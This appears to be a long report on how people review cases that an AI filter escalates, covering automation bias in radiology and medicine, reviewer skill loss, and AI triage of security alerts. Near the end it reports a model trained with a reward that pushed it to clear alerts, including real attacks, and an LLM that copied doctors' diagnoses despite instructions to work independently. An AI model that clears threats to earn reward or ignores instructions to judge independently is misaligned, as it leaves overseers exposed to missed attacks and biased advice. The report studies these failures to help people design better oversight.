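Bondi and colleagues asked 198 people recruited online to look for animals in 80 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The AI had deferred on all 80, and its best guess was right on half of them. The researchers varied whether they told people that the AI had deferred and whether they showed them its prediction. The table shows how often people were right. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published averages.

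| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Told that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

People did best when they were told that the AI had deferred but not what it had predicted. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants expected a difficult image and concentrated harder, but the study did not measure how long they took. The deferral message also appeared on only half of the photographs. On a filtered list it would apply to every case, and reviewers might soon stop noticing it.

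A second experiment is consistent with that. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023), 196 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. Two groups received images that an AI had delegated because it expected people to do better on them. The group that knew this got 84.5% right, and the other group got 83.7%. With about 65 people per group, however, the study could have missed an effect as large as the 3.5 points in the wildlife experiment.

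A third group classified randomly chosen images and got only 67.1% right. Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of that gap to greater confidence among people who worked on delegated images. But much of the gap probably comes from the selection, because the AI had picked images that suited people.

Telling people the AI has deferred can also do harm, especially when it defers on only part of a case. Jabbour and colleagues gave 259 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. The AI made separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. For one group, the software replaced predictions likely to mislead with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was mostly wrong.

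| | No AI | Prediction shown | "The model defers to you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment withheld | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the bad predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the AI's deferral to mean that the patient did not have the condition, although each had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Clinicians who had never used such a tool withheld needed treatment in 43% of cases, up from 30% without AI. Among experienced users, the figure rose only from 35% to 37%. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice may explain part of these differences.

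The equivalent risk in mammography is that a radiologist might search one breast less thoroughly because the software marked a spot only in the other. Hiding all the marks until she has judged both breasts avoids this.

### Seeing the label first

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured how radiologists respond to wrong labels. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. They believed the suggestions came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

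| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, so the figures cannot be applied directly to practice. The experiment also compares images given right suggestions with images given wrong ones, so some of the gap in accuracy might have existed without any suggestions.

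A smaller study avoids that problem because its nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how they rated scans on which the AI marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

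Labels can also lead reviewers to dismiss true positives. When Al-Bazzaz and colleagues showed radiologists the AI's scores and marks, the radiologists withdrew many positive assessments, including some of women with cancer. Explaining the AI's advice doesn't necessarily help. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

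Over-reliance does much less damage when the AI is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists assessed cases with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 observations met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error, which is 0.2% of the total but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. A pre-filter that sends reviewers the AI's hardest cases would make such harm more common among the cases they see, because the AI is wrong more often on those.

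### What hiding the label costs

Pesenti and colleagues cite an objection from earlier work that hiding the AI's opinion leaves people without help on the hardest cases. If the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, anchoring on it will usually improve the decision.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports roughly this result from a randomised trial with 70 American doctors. The doctors worked on difficult diagnostic cases with a customised version of GPT-4, a language model. One group could see the AI's analysis from the start. The other group wrote down its own answers before seeing the AI's analysis, and could then revise them.

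Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who gave their own answers first scored 75%, which rose to 82% after they saw the analysis. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6 points), but on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group did better by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16). The AI by itself scored between 87 and 90%, depending on the calculation, so following it was usually sensible. But seeing its analysis second lowered doctors' scores for diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases and raised them in 36%.

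The doctors' answers also anchored the language model. When its input included a doctor's answers, its analysis contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it analysed the case first. This happened even though it had been instructed to work independently. An organisation that uses a language model as a second opinion should therefore generate and store the model's answer before adding the reviewer's judgement to its input.

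A team can hide the label from the reviewer and still use it. GEMINI, the Scottish evaluation, kept the first readers' judgements independent by sending senior colleagues the cases that only the AI would have recalled.

### Judging first, then seeing the label

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, September 2026) reports a randomised test of whether it helps to make a judgment before seeing AI advice. The study included 240 student teachers in China, 160 of whom received AI advice on 12 classroom problems. Half of the advice was deliberately misleading. One group chose a plan and a reason before seeing the advice, and the other saw the advice first. The group that chose first was less susceptible to the misleading advice. Both groups could revise their answers, so the benefit did not come simply from the chance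 to revise.

When the advice was misleading, participants who judged first had 1.9 times the other group's odds of a correct final answer (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.6). When the advice was good, they had 0.82 times the other group's odds (0.60 to 1.13). The second difference could be due to chance, but it could also be real, because people who have committed to an answer may resist good advice. The participants were students, and half of the advice was wrong, so the benefit may be larger or smaller for experienced radiologists.

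In PRAIM, the German screening study, the viewer showed radiologists the AI's normal tag before they read an examination, but showed a warning about a suspicious area only after they had judged the examination normal. Both were used in live screening. Eisemann and colleagues report that the AI rated 3,959 examinations suspicious enough for a warning. In 2,233 of these, a radiologist using the viewer judged the examination normal and saw the warning. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of those warnings (48%). The table compares those examinations with the ones that went to a consensus meeting despite a normal tag. Its hours are calculated with the Norwegian allowances for meetings and recalls.

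| | Accepted warnings | Overruled normal tags |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 1,077 | 8,032 |
| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |
| Recalls per cancer | 2.7 | 95 |
| Radiologist hours per cancer | about 4 | about 180 |

Radiologists rejected more than half of the warnings, and about half of those they accepted did not lead to a recall. Nearly 38% of the recalls that did follow an accepted warning found cancer, compared with about 15% of recalls in the study as a whole. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would have missed these cancers without the warnings, but the second radiologist might have flagged some of them.

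Radiologists may have been right to reject the 1,156 warnings, or their distrust of the AI may have led them to miss cancers. The study did not establish how many of these women had cancer, and the researchers planned to examine this after two to three years. At the invented rate of 200 false recalls per cancer found, six cancers would have justified recalling all 1,156 women. If rejected warnings had been correct as often as accepted ones, about 220 of the women would have had cancer, but radiologists probably rejected the least convincing warnings.

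Overruling the normal tag was much less productive, with 1,885 healthy women recalled to find 20 cancers. These recalls can't all be attributed to distrust of the AI, because for 59% of women in the AI group only one of the two radiologists used the viewer, so the other may have flagged the examination without seeing the tag. By the invented exchange rate, 94 false recalls per cancer is still acceptable, but that doesn't count the time spent in more than 8,000 meetings.

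The control group's examinations, which the AI tagged but radiologists reported without its viewer, give some idea of what the tag changed.

| Examinations tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus meeting | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The tag did not noticeably reduce unnecessary meetings or recalls. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among the tagged examinations, but would have found about 36 at the control group's rate. They may have relied too much on the tag and looked less carefully. However, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, the comparison is unadjusted, and some control-group radiologists had seen the tags in their worklist before switching software. Even so, a programme should not assume that having a person read every examination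 makes a normal tag harmless.

PRAIM's warnings appeared only after a negative reading, so they could reveal missed cancers but not correct false alarms. Radiologists who rely on a late warning to catch their misses might also search less carefully the first time. A late label can also reassure reviewers without prompting them to look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing the AI's output. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

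### A rule for choosing

Whether to show the label first depends on how often the AI is right on the cases people receive. Let a be that share, G the rise in reviewers' accuracy when they see a correct label, and L the fall when they see a wrong one. Showing the label first improves accuracy if

a × G > (1 − a) × L

In the wildlife experiment, seeing the AI's prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. Showing the prediction would therefore improve accuracy overall only if the AI were right on more than 63% of the deferred photographs. It was right on 97.8% of the photographs it decided itself but only 57.7% of those it deferred. Filters that escalate uncertain cases generally have this problem, because they send reviewers the cases where the AI's labels are least reliable.

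When positives are rare, a programme should again treat positive and negative cases separately, and weigh false positives and false negatives as it did when setting the threshold.

The choice then depends on what the programme knows:

- If tests show that early labels improve decisions on the escalated cases, show them first. If the AI alone does even better, the programme should also ask why people are deciding these cases.
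- If early labels do harm or nobody has tested them, record the reviewer's judgement first and show the label only where the AI disagrees. In PRAIM, warnings appeared on only about 2% of the examinations without a normal tag, so second looks need not take much time.
- If reviewers tend to defend their first judgement, send disagreements to a colleague instead.

Inexperienced reviewers have the most to gain from judging first, since wrong labels influenced them most in both radiology experiments.

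### Test for over-reliance

The test compares reviewers' accuracy with and without the label, separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. The figures from the wildlife experiment show why reviewers must also be tested without the label. The figures for photographs the AI got right are calculated from the published averages.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
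| No label | 66.2% | 50.6% | 15.6 points |
| Prediction shown | 71.3% | 41.9% | 29.4 points |

More than half of the 29-point gap in the second row was there without the label, because people and the AI found many of the same photographs difficult. The label's effect is the change within each column, so a manager who saw only the second row might wrongly blame the label for the whole gap.

To run the test, a programme can randomly assign past escalated cases with known outcomes to two groups. Reviewers see the AI's label before they judge the cases in one group, and don't see it at all for the other. Each reviewer should read cases from both groups. Detecting a fall from 50.6% to 41.9% would take about 510 readings in each group, counting only cases where the AI is wrong, and more if a few people read the same images repeatedly.

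Recording which mistake the reviewer made also helps. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study in breast imaging, counted an answer as automation bias only if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. The opposite error is rejecting a correct label and getting the case wrong. A programme needs to count both, because training people to doubt the AI may reduce the first error while increasing the second.

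A programme that records reviewers' judgements before showing them the AI's label can continue much of this test in routine work. When a reviewer and the AI disagree, the programme has the reviewer's judgement from before seeing the label and the final one from after. It can also use the first judgements to measure how well reviewers do without help.

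## Keep up reviewers' skill when normal cases disappear

A filter that clears most normal examinations could weaken radiologists' skill in three ways. Experienced readers may get out of practice because they read fewer images. They may also lose their sense of how much healthy breasts vary, because the AI removes the most ordinary examinations. Trainees may never acquire that sense. Direct evidence is scarce, but a programme can calculate which normal examinations its readers will stop seeing and return some of them to the caseload with little effort.

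The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised this concern in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article mainly about controlling industrial plants. Designers automate the routine work and leave people the situations the machine can't handle, which demand unusual skill. But people lose skills they seldom use. Bainbridge added that early automated plants relied on staff who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. She proposed having operators take manual control briefly each shift or practice on a simulator.

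Her argument only partly fits screening, because a radiologist who uses an AI filter still judges difficult images every working day, whereas a plant operator may go months without having to take over.

### Count cancers and normal cases separately

The table shows one reader's year in the illustrative programme, where the AI clears 70% of examinations and 2 of every 70 cancers.

| | Examinations read | Women with cancer | Healthy women the AI would clear | Other healthy women |
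|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5,000 | 35 | 3,499 | 1,466 |
| Filter, same population | 1,500 | 34 | 0 | 1,466 |
| Filter, larger population | 5,000 | 113 | 0 | 4,887 |

If the population stays the same, the reader loses about 3,500 easy normal examinations but only one cancer, and she keeps every difficult healthy case. If she returns to 5,000 examinations by drawing on a population more than three times as large, she sees three times as many cancers as before, but still no easy normal images.

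Which of these happens depends on staffing. A programme with 100,000 examinations a year and double reading needs 40 readers at 5,000 readings each. After filtering, 60,000 readings remain, enough for 40 readers at 1,500 each or 12 readers at 5,000. Readers on the smaller team get far more practice with cancer, but if the software failed for a month, each would have to read about 1,400 examinations instead of the usual 420.

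Single reading of low-risk examinations, as in the Swedish MASAI trial, keeps more of the ordinary mix of cases. At that trial's rates, someone who now reads 5,000 examinations would read about 2,800, including about 32 from women with cancer and about 1,750 of the easy normal cases. However, the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest not replacing double reading with AI-supported single reading, based on evidence of very low certainty.

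Readers still need practice with the normal images that the AI clears, because they have to read them when the software is down or when they check the AI's decisions. It is plausible, though untested, that this practice also helps with escalated cases, because recognising that an unusual feature is harmless could depend on having seen thousands of ordinary breasts.

### Minimum reading volumes

Many countries require mammogram readers to read a minimum number of examinations. England requires 5,000 a year, according to the screening programme's *Guidance on reporting breast images from home*, updated in August 2025. The European Commission suggests between 3,500 and 11,000. The US regulation, published online as eCFR's *Quality standards*, requires 960 in 24 months.

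| | Requirement or recommendation | Examinations needed before a 70% filter |
|---|---|---|
| England | 5,000 a year | 16,700 a year |
| European Union | 3,500 to 11,000 a year | 11,700 to 36,700 a year |
| United States | 960 in 24 months | 3,200 in 24 months |

The evidence for these numbers is weak. The English minimum began as expert opinion, according to *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021), and the European Commission rates the evidence for its range as very low certainty. The 2021 study tested how reading volume relates to performance, using data on 759 English readers and 6.1 million women. The table gives its estimates by reading volume.

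| Examinations a year | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5.8% | 7.6 | 12.9% |
| 5,000 | 5.3% | 7.6 | 14.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.5% | 7.7 | 17.0% |

Readers with higher volumes recalled fewer healthy women and found as many cancers. Practice may have made them better, but services may also give more work to readers who are already good. High-volume readers probably also have longer sessions, and recalls fall as a session goes on. The study did not count interval cancers, so some high-volume readers may have missed more cancers.

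Other studies disagree about whether reading volume affects sensitivity. *A machine learning model based on readers’ characteristics to predict their performances* cites eight that found no link, five that found a positive one and one that found a curved relationship. *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists’ preferences* reports that radiologists in Norway did best at 4,000 to 10,000 examinations a year, and that sensitivity tended to fall above that. Volume may matter more for some findings than for others. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Experience, Breast Density and Screening Mammography* describes a study of 869 Australian radiologists, who needed to read more than 150 cases a week to recognise 80% of malignant calcifications. An AI filter that removed 70% of cases would cut 150 cases a week to 45.

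None of this research shows which cases provide useful practice, because on an ordinary list someone who reads twice as many examinations also sees twice as many cancers. The English pattern is weak evidence that healthy cases matter, since only false recalls changed, but readers may learn more from the hard healthy cases they keep than from the easy ones they lose.

The English figures allow a rough estimate of the harm. If lower volume causes the difference, a reader who drops from 5,000 to 1,500 examinations would recall about 5.9% of women instead of 5.3%. The same change in odds would raise false recalls in the illustrative programme from 158 to about 176 per 3,000 escalated examinations. That increase of about 18 is smaller than the increase from any of the shifts in decision criterion considered earlier, which added about 40 to 210. But the low-volume English readers still saw ordinary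 lists, so a filter could do more harm than this estimate.

A minimum number of examinations therefore makes little sense for filtered lists. It would disqualify a reader who sees 34 cancers in 1,500 examinations, and approve one who reads 5,000 with no easy normal images among them. A better rule would set one minimum for cancers, perhaps the 35 that the English rule now implies, and another for examinations from unfiltered lists, though nobody knows what the second number should be. The English rule already counts different kinds of case, since up to 1,000 of the 5,000 examinations it requires can be mammograms of women with symptoms.

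Upper limits need adjusting as well, because filtered examinations take longer to read. At the German reading times, 11,000 ordinary examinations take as long as about 8,200 filtered ones.

Low-volume readers would be the first to fall below the American rule's minimum. A radiologist who now reads 3,000 examinations in two years would read only 900 after filtering. She would have to read another 60 under supervision before she could work independently again. This would happen only if US law stopped requiring a physician to interpret every mammogram.

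### Evidence on skill loss

The best-known study of skill loss after exposure to AI, often called deskilling, concerns colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks suspected polyps on the screen, and used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

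Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of examinations (145 of 648), down from 28.4% (226 of 795). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors came to rely on the AI and were less focused without it.

But the two periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and total procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have spent less time on each patient. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report withdrawal time, the time doctors spend looking for polyps as they pull the instrument back. She also expects that some differences between the patients remained after adjustment. The centres with the highest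 detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, which may partly be a return to their usual level after an unusually good period.

With the AI switched on, doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they had found before they had any AI. In a randomised trial, the same product had raised detection by about 20%. Skill loss in unassisted work alone can't easily explain the lower rate with AI. Weaker skills could have lowered detection both with and without the AI, but so could different patients or a busier schedule. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

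*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

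After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group had clearly gained or lost skill by the end. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been at the start (0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure for adenomas was 0.69, which is below this range, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely, although the measures differ. The AI had not helped the experienced Norwegians, so they may never have depended on it.

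Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss was temporary, because they were still using AI on other days. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) counts against this explanation. The study followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms, and found no decline in performance in procedures done without AI. But doctors improve with time, which could hide a small loss.

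All three studies tested whether doctors searched less well without an AI that pointed out polyps during colonoscopy. A filter with hidden labels gives radiologists no such help. They still search every escalated image themselves, and only the mix of images changes. The colonoscopy studies are therefore indirect evidence at best, though they are more relevant to a filter that also marks suspicious areas.

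There is even less evidence from radiology. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to AI and found only the Polish study. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which detection fell when readers expected AI support, but that result concerns effort in the moment rather than lasting skill.

Cervical screening has used filters for much longer. In 1998, the FDA approved AutoPap, a system that scanned smears and let laboratories file up to a quarter of them as normal without human review, so screeners still saw plenty of normal slides. By the end of 2019, England's programme had gone further by testing every sample for human papillomavirus (HPV), the cause of nearly all cervical cancers, and sending only the positive ones for examination under a microscope. It concentrated this work in eight laboratories, which let each draw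 on a larger population.

The HPV test selects samples by infection rather than appearance, and most HPV-positive samples look normal, so screeners keep seeing normal cells. A mammography filter, by contrast, removes the images that look most normal. Evaluations of these changes have mostly measured detection and workload, so they provide little evidence about reviewers' skill.

### Hard cases may teach more

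A concentrated caseload could also improve skill. An American trainee must read at least 240 mammograms under supervision before working alone. At the prevalence in the example, 240 unfiltered examinations include one or two women with cancer, while 240 filtered ones include five or six. Someone who reads 5,000 filtered examinations a year sees as many cancers in that year as she would in more than three years of reading unfiltered ones at the same rate.

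Readers learn more from extra cases only if they find out which ones they got wrong, and they find out about missed cancers late, if at all. A trainee who has seen only images the AI escalated may also recall too many women when she first works without the filter.

Evidence from colonoscopy suggests that training with AI need not harm beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI had better quality measures in later examinations. However, the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, and Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain among beginners.

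### Compare the remedies

The hours in the table are for a reader with 1,500 filtered examinations a year and use the German reading times.

| Remedy | Extra reading time a year | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cleared cases, one in five on the list | 4 hours | 375 easy normal cases | Almost no extra cancers |
| One unfiltered session of 65 cases a month | 6 hours | About 550 easy normal cases in their usual mix | Readers switch between two kinds of list |
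| Two test sets of 60 cases | 2 hours, plus discussion | Difficult cases with immediate answers | Few normal cases, and no patient depends on the result |
| Archive of 1,000 old examinations | 14 hours, longer for trainees | An ordinary mix with known outcomes | Images become dated |
| Rotation to a service without a filter | None, if it replaces other reading | Ordinary live work | Impossible once every service has a filter |

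Having experienced readers review a random sample of the cases the AI cleared is the best default, because it also gives them some rest and checks the AI's accuracy. Sessions without AI filtering take the same time per easy case, about 39 seconds, and better prepare readers for a day when the software fails.

Test sets require little extra work where a scheme already exists. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) draws on data from 1,258 readers who took part in PERFORMS, the British scheme. Under *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*, English readers are expected to take part in such schemes and to compare their results with their everyday performance each year. The guidance also provides for interval cancer reviews and refresher courses. A programme would mainly have to add more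 normal cases to the sets.

Trainees need the archive most, and should work through it before they start on filtered lists. A programme should assemble the archive before filtering begins, while two radiologists still read every examination. The programme can add examinations the AI cleared once enough time has passed to know which women developed cancer.

Rotation can be done remotely. *Implementing remote image reading in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* allows one English service to read for another only if all its own readers still reach the annual minimum. If both services use a filter, readers who share cases see more cancers but no easy normal cases.

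The random cleared cases can also show whether readers are getting worse at recognising normal cases. In the Norwegian data, radiologists falsely recalled 1.4% of women in the range the AI would clear. At that rate, one reader would make about five false recalls among her 375 cleared cases, too few to judge her individually. All 40 readers together would make about 210, and chance would seldom produce more than 240. If the total exceeds 240, the programme should first check whether readers have become more willing to recall women from every part of the list. If the rise occurs only in the cleared cases, readers probably need to see more of them.

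## Manage alert queues in security, fraud and content moderation

Security analysts, fraud investigators and content moderators work through queues that refill all day. True cases are usually rarer than cancers among screened women. Unlike tumours, attackers and fraudsters change their methods to get past a filter, and harm grows while a case waits. A pre-filter can help these teams find far more true cases, but the work may be just as tiring because most of the alerts they review can still be false.

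### Most escalated alerts are still false

Suppose a company's security tools raise 10,000 alerts a day, of which 20 are real attacks, and its analysts can investigate 600. An AI filter escalates 600 alerts, including 18 of the 20 real attacks, and clears the rest.

| | Alerts | Real | Prevalence | False alerts per real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% | 499 |
| Cleared | 9,400 | 2 | 0.02% | 4,699 |
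| Escalated | 600 | 18 | 3% | 32 |

If the analysts had picked 600 alerts at random, they would have found about one real attack a day, so the filter is clearly worth having. But 97% of the alerts they investigate are still false. They also investigate as many as before, because nobody would have looked at the other 9,400 alerts anyway. In breast screening, by contrast, a filter removes readings that radiologists would otherwise have done.

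For half of the escalated alerts to be real, the filter could let through only 18 false ones, which means clearing 99.8% of false alerts instead of 94.2%. Real alerts are even rarer in many queues. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large organisation where only about 1 alert in 10,000 was related to a real attack. With the same filter, that organisation's analysts would see about 650 false alerts for every real one.

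Published tests can hide this problem, because attacks usually make up a far larger share of a test set than of a live queue. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised all 50 real alerts in a test set and wrongly flagged 4 of the 50 false ones. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI agent missed 14 of 475 real cases and wrongly flagged 85 of 319 false ones. The table applies these rates to the example.

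| | Real alerts escalated per day | False alerts escalated per day | Share real in the test | Share real in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 798 | 93% | 2.4% |
| SIR-Bench agent | 19 | 2,659 | 84% | 0.7% |

Both would escalate more alerts than the analysts can investigate. Newer models may do better, but a test with 50 false alerts is too small to show it. Four errors in 50 could mean anywhere from about 220 to 1,900 false alerts a day.

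Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response among people who handle many alerts, most of them false. Ndichu and colleagues describe three signs of it: analysts call too many harmless alerts malicious, leave too many undecided, or become less accurate as a shift goes on. The filter in the example deals with the backlog of undecided alerts but may do little for the other two problems. Tired analysts also suppress whole types of alert or skim the list by severity, which can let attackers go unnoticed.

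### Separate false alarms from harmless activity

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security staff and interviewed 21 at seven operations centres. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them". The figure was the analyst's impression, not a measurement. One survey respondent reported 1 real threat in 100 alerts, and another reported 50 in 200.

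The interviews showed that analysts use "false positive" for two different problems. A false alarm has no security-related event behind it. A benign trigger is an alarm that works as designed but responds to legitimate activity. For example, a tool may correctly report every computer with an outdated version of Java that the company keeps for business reasons. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most of the 99% were benign triggers.

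A more accurate detector reduces false alarms, but recognising that an alert has a harmless cause often takes information the alert doesn't contain. One team investigated a surge of unusual network traffic and learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them. A filter with access to a record of planned changes could have cleared those alerts. But an exception that clears every alert about outdated Java will also clear the alert raised when an attacker exploits it, so each exception should list the machines it covers and have an expiry date.

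Teams should also record the two kinds of dismissal, benign positives and false positives, separately so that a filter can learn the difference. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024) presents a dataset of a million incidents graded as true positives, benign positives or false positives.

Analysts' decisions are an imperfect standard. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) reports a study in which 12 employees judged real alarms from their own operations centre. The employees were right in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct justification. If analysts in the example were right on 83% of real and false alerts alike, they would identify about 15 real incidents among the 600 escalated alerts and mistake about 99 false alerts for incidents.

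### Count the attacks that a filter loses

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) points out that a cleared alert may never be looked at again. Reports of AI filters still tend to lead with the number of alerts removed. A survey by Ndichu and colleagues cites DeepCASE, which cut analysts' workload by 90.5% by grouping similar sequences of events so that analysts could judge a whole group at once. But only a small share of the survey's 87 core studies come from working operations centres.

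*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes one live deployment of a system that learned from analysts' past actions. Over six months, the system reduced the alerts shown to analysts by 61%, with a false-negative rate of 1.36%. That reduction is useful, but in the example it would still leave 3,900 alerts a day for analysts who can investigate 600, and only 0.5% of the 3,900 would be real.

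An AI filter can also perform worse than a simple rule. *CT0* (2026) describes a test on 1.59 million alerts in about 47,000 groups, with capacity to review a quarter of the groups. Ranking the groups by number of alerts alone kept 42.4% of those that belonged to an attack. A trained model kept 6.0%, less than the roughly 25% that random selection would have kept. The model's inputs were little more than the type of alert and a rough count. Before buying a filter, a team should compare it with ranking by alert count and with random selection.

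In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) measured losses in a simulation of a large technology company that included 26 types of attack and harmless activity resembling them. Conventional software combined weak signals into alerts, and a language model cleared the alerts it classified as harmless. The software detected 39 of 73 attacks.

| | Detected attacks that analysts could still find | False alerts per day |
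|---|---|---|
| No language model | 39 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with limits | 28 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 4 | 27 | 3.3 |

Gemini 4 removed 90% of the false alerts but also hid 12 of the 39 attacks. Under the limits in the third row, the model could clear an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 90% and the alert's risk score was below 0.9.

Canale then combined these limits with better detection software and sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. In three simulated runs, 102 of 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25 and cut false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new runs, it missed 4 of 23. The simulation is one independent researcher's work and assumes ideal logging, so the model could miss more attacks in practice.

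One attack often sets off several alerts, so analysts have more than one chance to find it. Gemini 4 cleared 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but in the original three runs, another alert from each of those attacks reached an analyst. A team should therefore count the attacks that never reach an analyst as well as the alerts wrongly cleared.

Training can push a model towards clearing too much. Canale rewarded a small model with 1 point for clearing a false alert and none for escalating it. Escalating an attack earned half a point, and clearing one cost a point. If p is the probability of an attack, clearing pays when

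(1 − p) − p > 0.5p

which is true whenever p is below 0.4. The reward thus favours clearing an alert that has a 39% chance of being an attack. The model had wrongly cleared 36% of alerts from unfamiliar attack types before this training, and it cleared between 43 and 86% after it. Canale suspects the reward but could not test that explanation directly. Anyone who trains a filter this way should first work out the threshold that the rewards imply.

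### Reported emails are an easier queue

Filtering helps analysts more when true cases are common. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft product that clears emails it classifies as harmless. The company's employees had reported the test emails as suspicious, and about 12% were malicious. Bono, who works for Microsoft, randomly assigned 167 security analysts to work with or without the product.

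In the trial, analysts with AI support judged every email. Bono calculated that if they had seen only the emails the AI flagged as malicious, they would have found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without AI. Filtering out harmless emails accounted for 83% of the gain, and the AI's verdicts and explanations accounted for the rest.

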